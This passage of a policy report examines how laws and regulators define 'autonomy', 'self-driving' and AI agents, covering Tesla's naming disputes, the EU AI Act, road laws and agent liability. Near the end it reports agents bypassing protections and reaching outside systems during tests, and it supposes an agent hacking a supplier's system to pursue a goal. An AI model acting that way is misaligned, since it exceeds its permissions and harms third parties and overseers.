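Tesla had sued the DMV four days before that announcement. The company asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate the order, which would remove the finding from its record (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). Tesla made three main arguments, some stronger than others.

First, Tesla argues that the DMV never proved that consumers in California were confused. This argument fails if the court agrees with the judge that the DMV can act before anyone is deceived. Even if the court requires evidence of confusion, Tesla's own poll seems to provide some.

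Tesla also points to its warnings. According to the complaint, as summarized in heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, nobody can buy or use the features without repeatedly reading that they are not autonomous and need constant supervision. This is the company's best argument because it applies to every buyer, not only those who look up the manual. But it doesn't show that the warnings corrected the impression made by the name. In Singer and Jenness's experiment, drivers could know the rule and still overestimate the car.

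Third, Tesla argues that the DMV had known about the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016, and delayed acting. What the DMV knew has no bearing on what buyers understood, although such a delay might make a penalty seem unfair.

The DMV has said it will defend the judge's findings, and the suit appears to be still pending. The findings matter to Tesla even though it has already changed the names, because people suing over crashes could cite them. In one lawsuit over a fatal crash with Enhanced Autopilot switched on, a jury held Tesla partly liable, and the judgment came to $243 million.

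Tesla's customers have had less success than the DMV. In August 2025 a federal judge allowed some California buyers to bring a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. The judge reasoned that Tesla sells directly to the public, so anyone considering an expensive package had very likely visited its website, according to *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025). Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that an appeals court threw out the order on October 16, 2026.

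Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the appeals court decertified the classes for lack of proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement on the website about the cars' hardware. The court did not decide whether the name was misleading. A claim about the name might avoid the problem of proof, since everyone who buys "Full Self-Driving" sees the name, but buyers might still have understood it in different ways.

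### One family of features under two names

In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved "FSD Supervised" for use in the Netherlands after testing it for more than a year and a half. The RDW wrote in its announcement, "A vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving." It explained that the system can take over many driving tasks but the driver remains responsible. Sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and that their hands are free to take the wheel. A driver who keeps ignoring the warnings temporarily loses access to the system.

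The RDW approved a product with "self-driving" in its name while telling the public that the product does not make a car self-driving. The statement was clear, but someone who sees the name in a showroom may not have read it.

Approval of Tesla's driver assistance system across the European Union required a majority vote of the member states, which gave Germany some leverage. Hesse (2026) reports in *Teslas Fahrassistent* that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, discussed the system with the German transport minister, Steffen Bilger, on September 9, 2026. The meeting became public only when the ministry answered a question from parliament.

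On October 6 the German ministry called Tesla's name "FSD – Full Self-Driving Supervised" misleading in a published position, because the system doesn't take over the full driving task and the driver must pay attention at all times and remains fully responsible (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). The ministry said Tesla had offered during talks in September to call the system "Tesla Assisted Driving".

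The ministry's page, BMV's *Aktueller Stand bei der Genehmigung eines Tesla-Assistenzsystems*, calls the product an "assistance system" in its title, and its summary says that Bilger wants the system approved throughout Europe soon. So the ministry objected to the name but supported the product. The new name came out of a negotiation, so it shows what one government was willing to accept but doesn't settle how a German court would rule.

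Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that within days Tesla was using the new name on its European websites while keeping "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on its American one. The RDW says the European software differs from the American version and the two are not directly comparable. But drivers in both places must supervise the car at all times, so their duties can't explain the difference in names.

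"Assisted" is also the word that BASt, the German road research institute, uses for systems of this kind, and it describes the driver's position far better than "self-driving" does. But Lambert found that, apart from the new product name, Tesla's German page was a translation of the American one. Tesla still promised that the car would drive "almost anywhere" under supervision, and it ended the page with a section called "The future is autonomous". Buyers form their impression from the whole page, so a regulator who checks only the name can miss much of what shapes it.

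### Rules that reserve words in advance

The California case took more than four years from the start of the investigation to the change of name, and Tesla kept selling cars with Autopilot throughout. Meanwhile, California's legislature passed a law against making buyers think that a car has more autonomous capability than it does, but someone still has to establish in each case what buyers think. The United Kingdom and China have tried to settle part of that question in advance by deciding which products may use certain words.

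Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorize a vehicle as self-driving if it passes a "self-driving test". To pass, the vehicle must have a feature designed to let it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A Level 2 car fails this test however well it drives, because its driver has to monitor the road.

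The Act has two marketing offenses. Section 78 lets ministers list terms that businesses may use only for authorized vehicles. Section 79 is broader and covers any business communication likely to confuse people about whether an unauthorized vehicle can drive itself safely and legally without someone monitoring it.

The two offenses require prosecutors to prove different things. Suppose ministers put "self-driving" on the list and a dealer advertises a Level 2 car as "self-driving (supervised)". Under section 78, a prosecutor would mainly have to show that the dealer used the word and that the car had no authorization. Adding "supervised" would probably not help the dealer. Under section 79, the prosecutor would have to show that the advertisement was likely to confuse, and the dealer could argue that "supervised" prevented confusion.

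A list is predictable because a company can check it before choosing a name. But companies can also invent a name that isn't on it. A list of phrases such as "self-driving" and "driverless" might not cover "Autopilot" or a new brand name that suggests the same thing. The general offense in section 79 is meant to cover such names, but applying it reopens the argument about what buyers understand.

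Neither offense was in force when the government consulted on the list of terms in June 2025. At that time it planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. Section 78 also has no effect until ministers list some words.

Chinese regulators moved faster. In late March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 crashed and killed three people. Its driver assistance had been on until seconds before the impact. On April 16, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology summoned about 60 car industry representatives and told them to stop advertising driver assistance as "autonomous driving" or "smart driving". They were to call it "combined assisted driving" and give the level number. That August, the ministry and the market regulator published a draft notice that would also ban companies from using names that imply such a system can be used as an automated driving system.

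"Smart driving" is vague and arguably not false, so the Chinese limits go further than a rule against false statements. They also make the level number part of the approved wording. Buyers then need to know what "Level 2" means, and Seppelt and colleagues' results suggest that many will not know.

### Claims about AI software

The best-known cases about software concern statements to investors, and they turn on whether people were secretly doing the work.

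Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice assistant, Presto Voice, that took drive-through orders. The company said publicly that its technology eliminated the need for human order takers. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, found that people had to step in on the vast majority of orders and that Presto had failed to disclose that another company's technology ran the assistant for a time. The SEC ordered Presto to stop violating the law but imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and finances. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings.

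Nate was a shopping app that promised to complete a purchase on any website with one tap. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged its founder with fraud, and the SEC filed a parallel civil case. They allege that he raised over $40 million by telling investors that the app's AI made purchases without human involvement, except in unusual cases. According to the prosecutors, the app automated effectively none of the purchases, and workers in the Philippines filled in the orders by hand.

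In both cases the authorities could count the orders that a person had handled, so they didn't need a survey to find out what "without human intervention" means. The claims were about automation, and neither case depended on how far the software made its own decisions. A claim that a program is an "agent" or "decides autonomously" would be much harder to test this way, because there is no agreed measure to compare it with.

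Tesla's product names suggested that customers could leave the driving to the car when they could not. In the Presto and Nate cases, the people allegedly deceived were investors, who thought they were paying for technology. Users may have received exactly what they ordered. A claim about autonomy can therefore defraud investors even if it does not harm users.

In August 2026, the UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) published advice on advertising AI assistants to the public, *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads*. Its basic rule is that "what the ad promises, the product should deliver". The ASA compares an objective claim with the evidence the advertiser holds rather than judging the product itself, so the burden of proof is on the company. For example, the maker of a diet app that claims to calculate a meal's nutrients from a photo needs evidence that the results are accurate.

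The ASA gives advertisers more freedom with vague praise. It says a claim about something as nebulous as "productivity" may count as obvious exaggeration or opinion, which the rules permit. It once accepted a car insurer's claim that its product "really solves your problems". The ASA is stricter about promises that software will earn money with little human effort, which it compares to the unrealistic earnings claims it has ruled against in advertisements for multi-level marketing.

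The advice comes close to distinguishing between assisting someone and doing the whole task, though it does not discuss the words "agent" or "autonomous". An advertisement for an AI homework helper might break the rules if it shows something nearer to "a robotic ghost writer than a spellchecker". The objection is that the advertisement would be irresponsible, even if the software could write the essay. The ASA's earlier advice, *AI as a marketing term*, says more generally that marketers should not mislead people about what their AI products are or can do.

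This advice shows how the ASA expects to apply its existing code, but it is not a set of rulings. Under that code, a company that advertises "a fully autonomous accountant" would probably have to show that the software does the accounting by itself, and would struggle to do so if a bookkeeper has to approve every payment. "Your brilliant new accountant" might be easier to defend, because it sounds more like exaggeration than a claim anyone could check.

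### When a qualifier is enough

On the first legal question, the authorities mostly ask what an average or reasonable person would take the words to mean, and they don't accept the seller's private definition or an engineer's. This matters for AI software because "autonomous" has many definitions, and a company could defend its use of the word by citing whichever one suits it. A judge who followed the California reasoning would instead ask whether a reasonable customer might think that nobody needs to check the results.

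It is less clear how many people have to misunderstand a name before it counts as misleading. The California judge ruled against "Full Self-Driving" without needing to know what percentage of people misunderstood it, because she found the words themselves false. The percentage should matter more for an ambiguous name, since almost any phrase will confuse somebody.

On the second question the authorities disagree:

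| Name | Where the explanation was | Who judged it | Was the explanation enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Tesla's website | Higher court in Munich, 2021 | Yes, reportedly |
| Autopilot | Marketing materials and manuals | California judge, 2025 | No |
| Full Self-Driving Capability | Marketing materials and manuals | California judge, 2025 | No |
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | In the name | California DMV, 2025 and 2026 | Yes |
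| Full Self-Driving Supervised | In the name | German transport ministry, 2026 | No |

Under the ASA's advertising code, a qualification may clarify a claim but must not contradict it. US federal courts apply a similar idea to food and cosmetics under California's consumer laws. In 2008 an appeals court held that shoppers need not check a misleading claim on the front of a box against the small print on the side. In 2023 the same court held that if the front is ambiguous rather than misleading, the back label can settle what it means.

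By that standard, "Autopilot" is the easier name to defend. It can mean a system that a person supervises, and a clear explanation nearby could tell buyers that Tesla intends this meaning. The California judge would not accept such an explanation even for this name, apparently because she thought the ambiguity was deliberate.

"Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is harder to judge. Tesla could argue that the two parts are consistent, since a car might do all the steering and braking while its driver watches, just as a learner drives under supervision. The German ministry answers that watching the road and responding to danger are part of driving, so a system that leaves them to a person isn't fully driving the car. J3016 also includes monitoring the road in the driving task.

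In the Ipsos survey for the UK's Department for Transport, the qualifier "(Supervised)" prevented the worst misunderstanding but left most of the milder ones. That is a real gain for safety. But if a regulator's test is whether the qualifier tells people that they must watch the road the whole time, it fails for most of those who misunderstand the name.

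## How laws and official guidance use levels and the word autonomy

A court judging an advertisement has to work out what buyers think "autonomous" means, but a legislature can define the word. Its definition may determine which companies need a permit, have to keep records or must pay for damage. A word can also appear in a law and have no legal effect. One way to check is to imagine the law without the word and see whether the duties attached to any product would change.

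The European Union's AI Act uses "autonomy" to describe what it covers. Road laws use "autonomous" to mark where different rules begin, and newer guidance on AI agents uses levels to grade duties from light to heavy.

### "Varying levels of autonomy" in the EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act applies only to "AI systems", so most of the law doesn't cover a product that falls outside the definition. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), on a blog for privacy lawyers, stresses that large fines can depend on this definition. They can reach 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices and 3 percent for breaking the rules on high-risk systems.

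Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's briefing, quotes the definition in Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act. Under this definition, an AI system is machine-based and "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". It may adapt after deployment, and it infers from its input how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" that can influence its surroundings.

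Recital 12, a passage in the Act's preamble, explains the phrase about autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention, as quoted in the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). Autonomy here means operating with less human involvement, so a system can qualify without choosing its goals or even its means. Neither the recital nor the guidelines are binding. Recitals only help to interpret a law. The European Commission says in *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* that it will update its guidelines as new questions arise.

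The EU AI Act has no numbered levels of autonomy, although its phrase "varying levels" sounds like a reference to a scale. The phrase comes from the OECD's 2023 definition of an AI system, which ends with a separate note that systems vary in how autonomous and adaptive they are. EU lawmakers moved that note into the main sentence of their definition, where it reads like a condition a product has to meet.

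The autonomy condition in the Act's definition of an AI system is very easy to meet. According to Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system*, under the guidelines it excludes only systems that require full manual control. AOC's *La Comissió Europea publica unes directrius sobre la definició de sistemes d'IA*, a summary from a Catalan public body, gives the same interpretation. A crane that moves only when its operator moves a lever would be an example of an excluded system. But the Act would exclude the crane even without the autonomy condition, because the crane doesn't infer anything from its input.

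An assistive tool is therefore covered if it uses AI. Under the guidelines, a system has some independence if it produces an output by itself, even if a person has to supply all the input. A grammar checker built on a language model meets this standard because nobody specifies which phrases it should mark. The definition also lists "recommendations" among the outputs, and many assistive tools produce these. Calling a product an assistant, or requiring a person to approve everything it does, doesn't take it outside the Act.

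The requirement that a system "infers" excludes far more software than the phrase about autonomy does. Recital 12 leaves out software that only follows rules written entirely by people. A script that emails a sales chart every Monday therefore falls outside the Act despite having plenty of autonomy in the recital's sense, while a chatbot that answers one question at a time is covered despite having less. Deleting the phrase about autonomy would probably not change whether the Act covers either of them, or almost any other product.

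The Act treats some assistive tools more lightly, under a provision that does not mention autonomy. The Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, that normally make a system "high-risk". Under Article 6(3), a system on the list can avoid that category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only improves the result of work that a person has already completed. Software that tidies the wording of a recruiter's finished assessment might qualify, but software that ranks the applicants would not, even if the recruiter makes the final choice. The exemption depends on how much of the task the software performs and how much it influences the decision.

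Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems to suit their risks, "level of autonomy" and context of use. A system's autonomy can therefore affect how much oversight a company has to provide, but the company and its regulator have no scale to consult if they disagree.

### Autonomy as a reason to regulate a model

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie chatbots and agents. Developers of models "with systemic risk" have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but the European Commission can also designate models below that figure.

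Annex XIII lists the factors the Commission should consider. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page gives a shorter version of the list, which includes a model's "level of autonomy and scalability", the size of its training data, its number of users and the tools it can access. The Commission says in its answers on AI agents that factors such as autonomy or tool use "can be decisive".

The word "autonomy" could therefore change a company's duties. For example, a small company might train a model cheaply, well below the threshold, and find that it is good at running long projects unattended. The model's autonomy would give the Commission grounds to designate it, and the company would then have new duties.

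A company can't easily predict whether the Commission will designate its model because of its autonomy. The Commission can cite autonomy as a reason, but the Annex only lists it under benchmarks and evaluations of what a model can do, without naming a test or setting a threshold. How independently a model operates also depends on the product built around it, which another company may have designed. And because the Commission weighs all the criteria together, it might designate the same model for its tools or its number of users instead.

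Some of the Commission's advisers would give autonomy more weight. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) describes a joint statement that the Commission's scientific advisers and ethics group published on November 16, 2026. They want stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for uses of AI that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. Listing these three properties separately is sensible because a system can have any one of them without the others.

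### Level 3 as a threshold in US states

Whether a statute says "autonomous" or "automated" is a poor guide to the level of automation it covers. Nevada defines an autonomous vehicle as one with an automated driving system designed to function at Level 3, 4 or 5 of J3016. California sets nearly the same threshold without using the numbers. Its statute covers technology that can drive a car without a person's active physical control or monitoring, and it expressly excludes driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. Texas uses the word "automated" but sets a higher threshold, roughly Level 4, because the system must also be able to handle its own failures.

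A company that tests an autonomous vehicle on California's roads needs a permit, trained test drivers and $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee, and it must report collisions to the DMV. None of these requirements apply to a company that sells a Level 2 feature, even if its customers use the feature on the same streets.

Uber tried to use this difference in December 2016, when it began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a permit. It argued that the cars were not autonomous under California law because an employee behind the wheel had to monitor them, just as a Tesla owner has to monitor Autopilot. The DMV disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars within about a week. Uber moved the cars to Arizona and obtained a California permit the following March.

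Tesla made a similar argument with more success. In late 2020 it began giving some customers software that could drive on city streets, and its lawyers told the DMV that neither Autopilot nor "Full Self-Driving Capability" made a car autonomous. They said the city-street software was at Level 2 and would stay there in its final release. The DMV accepted this at first. In January 2022 it told Tesla that it was reconsidering, citing software updates, videos of dangerous use and federal investigations. It filed its formal case over Tesla's advertising that July.

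In both companies' cars, a person sat behind the wheel and watched the road, but the companies said they were building different products. Uber wanted cars that would eventually need no driver, whereas Tesla described a feature that would always need one. J3016 bases levels on the manufacturer's design intent, so a law that uses those levels depends partly on what manufacturers say about their plans.

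A manufacturer can thus keep a product outside the permit rules by designating it Level 2. This can be legitimate, because a feature that depends on its driver should come with different duties from a driverless taxi. But a company that has told an official its car isn't autonomous will find it harder to tell customers that the car drives itself, as Tesla found in the advertising case.

Cars with Level 2 systems are still regulated. Federal law on safety defects applies to the whole car, whatever its features are called. Since 2021 NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, has required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems as well as more automated ones. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars after NHTSA found that Autopilot might not do enough to prevent misuse.

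State thresholds change who is regulated, but this effect comes from the legal definitions and very little from the word "autonomous". If California had called its category "Class B vehicles" and kept the test about monitoring, Uber would still have needed a permit.

### "Automated" and "autonomous" in German road law

German law uses "automated" and "autonomous" for two categories of driving, each with its own duties. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, traces the categories to two amendments of the Road Traffic Act. The 2017 amendment permits "highly or fully automated" driving functions, which the research service equates with Level 3. The 2021 amendment permits "autonomous" driving at Level 4, but only in a local area that the authorities have approved.

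A driver using an automated function has the usual Level 3 duties, whereas an autonomous vehicle doesn't need a driver. Its owner has additional duties, and a person outside the vehicle must act as its "technical supervision", with the ability to switch it off or approve a maneuver. The vehicle must stay within its approved area, so despite being called "autonomous" it can drive in fewer places than many Level 3 cars.

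The older term is badly out of step with the vocabulary that engineers use:

| German term | Meaning in the Road Traffic Act | Meaning in the German names for J3016's levels |
|---|---|---|
| *Hochautomatisiert* (highly automated) | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| *Vollautomatisiert* (fully automated) | Level 3 | Level 5 |
| *Autonom* (autonomous) | Level 4, in approved areas | Not used |

The mismatch goes back to a scale with levels from 0 to 4 that a round table at the transport ministry had drawn up. The 2017 bill relied on Levels 3 and 4 of that scale, but J3016's six levels have since become the standard reference in Germany. Even experts now find the terms hard to distinguish. The research service itself uses "fully automated" for Level 3 when it discusses the statute and for Level 4 when it discusses liability.

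A government bill that reached parliament in early 2026 would replace "highly or fully automated" with "automated". The government wants to match international usage and make the contrast with "autonomous" clearer. The renaming by itself would not change any car's category, because each category depends on a list of things the vehicle must be able to do. The change would still be worthwhile because it would make the law easier to read.

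The boundary between the categories matters more than their names, because a Level 4 vehicle needs an approved operating area and a Level 3 car doesn't. Under EU rules, a manufacturer can get approval for Level 4 vehicles only in small series of up to 1,500. Creating these legal categories has not led to many automated vehicles on the road. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both obtained approval for Level 3 systems, then announced in early 2026 that they would stop offering them because of high costs and weak demand.

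### The British military definition

In 2011 the UK's Ministry of Defence published a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft that separated automation from autonomy more sharply than almost any other official text. In the note, an automated system follows preset rules, so anyone who knows them can predict what it will do. An autonomous system must be "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and of choosing a course of action without depending on human oversight.

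This resembles the distinction that critics of levels schemes want, but the ministry defined autonomy so strictly that no existing weapon met the definition. Royal Navy ships carry the Phalanx, a gun that can detect incoming missiles, select them as targets and fire without a human command once its crew has put it in automatic mode. It doesn't understand anyone's intentions, so under the British definition it was automated rather than autonomous. It is autonomous under the definition the US Department of Defense has used since 2012, which covers any weapon that "can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator.

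The British government also said repeatedly that it had no fully autonomous weapons and didn't intend to develop any. Under its definition, this commitment excluded almost no weapons that engineers knew how to build. *AI in the UK*, a report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (2018), criticized the definition as out of step with those of most other governments. The committee thought the definition limited Britain's ability to take part in international talks on autonomous weapons, since the other delegations were discussing a different class of machine. It asked the government to adopt a definition closer to theirs.

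The government refused at the time but later stopped relying on the definition. In 2023 the ministry told another Lords committee that it had no operative definition of an autonomous weapon and was wary of adopting one, partly because a narrow definition could quickly go out of date. Its 2022 policy on military AI instead requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This requirement covers the Phalanx as well as anything more advanced, although "context-appropriate" leaves the ministry a lot of discretion.

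International law requires Britain to review new weapons whether or not the ministry calls them autonomous, so the old definition didn't exempt any weapon from the law. It did change how much the government was promising politically, and so how much Parliament and other countries could hold it to.

In the United States the classification has a direct effect, because senior officials have to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The rules exempt some defensive systems that a human operator supervises, such as the Phalanx gun, so neither country subjected it to a special review for autonomy. But an explicit exemption is easier to debate than a definition that implicitly excludes everything, because anybody can read the exemption and ask whether it is too wide.

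### Levels as tiers of duty for AI agents

Some researchers want to use levels for AI agents to decide who should pay when an agent causes harm. Smakman and colleagues propose a preliminary "autonomy taxonomy" for this purpose in *Levels of Autonomy*, a paper on liability that shares its main title with the one by Feng, McDonald and Zhang. They draw on tort law, under which people can claim compensation for wrongs, and use the UK's Automated Vehicles Act as a case study. They consider systems that carry out complex, open-ended tasks independently, so "autonomy" here mainly means independence from people.

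The Act is an attractive model because it defines when responsibility passes from the driver to a company. While an authorized self-driving feature is driving, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives, and the company that obtained the authorization is responsible instead. A similar rule for agents might hold users responsible for payments they approve and suppliers responsible for payments the agent makes alone.

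The rule would be harder to apply to agents. The British government has to authorize each self-driving vehicle and identify a responsible company before anyone relies on the rule, but no authority does this for general-purpose agents. Suppliers could also exploit the rule by adding an approval button, which would bring an agent down a level and shift the blame to its user. Courts would then need to decide whether the approval was meaningful, so the level itself would do little to settle who was to blame.

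The TrustX framework by Liu and colleagues is meant for companies assessing their own agents. It assigns each agent to a low, medium or high risk tier, and the tier determines the controls. Low-risk agents need documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. Medium-risk agents also need measures such as a kill switch and closer monitoring, and high-risk agents need outside validation. The framework's seven types of agent include "decision support systems" and "knowledge assistants", so assistive tools have to go through the process too.

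The assessor scores an agent 1, 2 or 3 on up to twelve dimensions, including its access to sensitive data, the scale of harm it could do, and whether people can undo its actions. The assessor also picks one of Feng, McDonald and Zhang's five levels. The tier then follows from these rules:

- **High:** any dimension scores 3, or the agent is at Level 5.
- **Medium:** the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. Levels 3 and 4 can also lift an agent that is on the border between low and medium.
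- **Low:** every dimension scores 1.

Worked through, the rules leave the autonomy level very little to do. An average of 1.5 is impossible unless some dimension scores at least 2, and a single 2 already makes the agent medium-risk. The average therefore never changes the result. For the same reason there is no real border between low and medium, so on a literal reading Levels 3 and 4 have no effect. Three invented agents show what remains:

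| Agent | Autonomy level | Scores | Tier without the level | Final tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note-taking assistant that remembers every past session | 1 | Persistence 3, the rest 1 | High | High |
| Agent that sorts a user's downloads and asks for advice | 3 | Autonomy 2, the rest 1 | Medium | Medium |
| Agent that sorts the same files while the user can only watch or press stop | 5 | Autonomy 2, the rest 1 | Medium | High |

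Only the third agent's tier depends on the level. But an assessor who didn't count an off-switch as real oversight would give that agent a 3 on the autonomy dimension, and it would be high-risk anyway.

TrustX sorts agents by risk, although it includes an autonomy scale. It handles weighting well, because safer properties can't offset a dangerous one. But it also puts many agents in the high tier. Long-term memory is enough to put an agent there, and so is access to regulated data, which many useful office agents need, so the note-taking assistant ends up in the same tier as an agent that moves a company's money.

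Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government agency responsible for the digital economy, published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* as voluntary guidance in January 2026. The framework has no fixed tiers. The agency asks organizations to assess each use of an agent by such factors as the agent's autonomy, how sensitive the data is, whether the agent can change records or only read them, and whether people can reverse its actions.

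The framework also separates an agent's "action-space", which depends on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, which depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved. A single level would merge the two. An agent that must follow a detailed written procedure has less autonomy than one that plans its own work, even if both can use the same database. This use of the word is closer than the EU AI Act's to autonomy in the sense of choosing the means. The framework presents autonomy as something an organization should set, for instance by giving the agent a fixed procedure or requiring approval before an irreversible action.

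None of these three schemes has changed who is regulated. One is an academic proposal and the other two are voluntary. They could still affect what a careful company does, and a court might treat official guidance like Singapore's as evidence of what reasonable care involves.

### Holding a business responsible whatever the label

Regulators in the UK and the United States have applied existing law to the businesses that use or supply AI agents and have largely avoided classifying the agents themselves. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), says that businesses are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company built it. If a shop's refund agent ignores customers' cancellation rights, the shop has broken the law, whether it calls the software an assistant or an autonomous agent,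 and can be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

Four British regulators took the same approach in the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement published on October 30. The DRCF is a forum where the CMA works with the regulators for financial services, data protection and communications. The statement explains how existing legal frameworks apply to "personal AI agents", which act for individual consumers, and how the regulators will cooperate as more people use them. On November 16 the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about what it expects of firms that launch such products.

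The data protection regulator had been blunter earlier in October, after reports that agents had bypassed protections and reached outside systems during tests. Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Neely, 2026, *AI agents*).

In the United States, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took a similar position at a Reuters event on September 25. *A view from DC*, an opinion column by Zweifel-Keegan published on October 2, reports that Ferguson thought it was too early for new laws and that the FTC's job was to enforce the ones it has. Ferguson also objected to language that makes agents sound like people, which he regards as a way for companies to avoid liability. When somebody tells a tool to do something and it does, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?"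 His remarks are not a formal rule, but news reports that week said the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR.

The two countries' regulators describe the technology in opposite ways. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* calls agentic AI "a shift from AI as a tool, to AI as an agent". The paper doesn't set policy, as PPC Land's *UK regulators warn agentic AI is already here* notes. Ferguson insists that agents are still tools. Yet both would hold a business responsible for what its agent does to customers, which suggests that the choice of word has little effect on their view of the law.

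The British approach treats autonomy as a setting that customers control. When Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the UK on November 24, the CMA (2026) said that suppliers must let consumers easily control what an agent can access and "its level of autonomy". Autonomy here means what the agent is permitted to do without asking the customer. Customers should know how much that is and what will happen if they change it. The CMA also expects the way a supplier presents an agent to match how it works in practice, so a misleading label could break the law. Meta had already changed its terms and conditions after talks with the CMA.

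Making the business responsible has a big advantage over using levels, because a company can't avoid its duties by choosing a lower level. It works best when one business clearly decides how to use the agent. The shop can test its refund agent and check a sample of the results, as the CMA recommends. But it can't examine how an AI company trained the underlying model, and it may be too small to demand answers. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that important gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of models. With a personal agent, the consumer chooses the task and the permissions, so it may be unclear whether the consumer or the supplier should bear the cost of a bad purchase. The CMA says the terms should contain no surprises about this, which helps customers know what to expect but doesn't settle who should pay.

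Ferguson's comparison with a tool also fits some cases better than others. If an agent sends an email because a manager told it to, the manager is responsible. But suppose the manager asks it to find out why a supplier is late, and the agent breaks into the supplier's computer system. Consumer protection law may still reach the company, but other laws depend on what a person intended. Zweifel-Keegan describes Senate testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm, who agrees that an agent's actions are not independent of its creators but thinks hacking laws are badly equipped to deal with them. The main federal hacking statute requires someone to access a computer intentionally, and in this example neither the manager nor the developer did. This problem will arise more often as agents decide more for themselves how to reach a goal, whether or not the law calls them autonomous.
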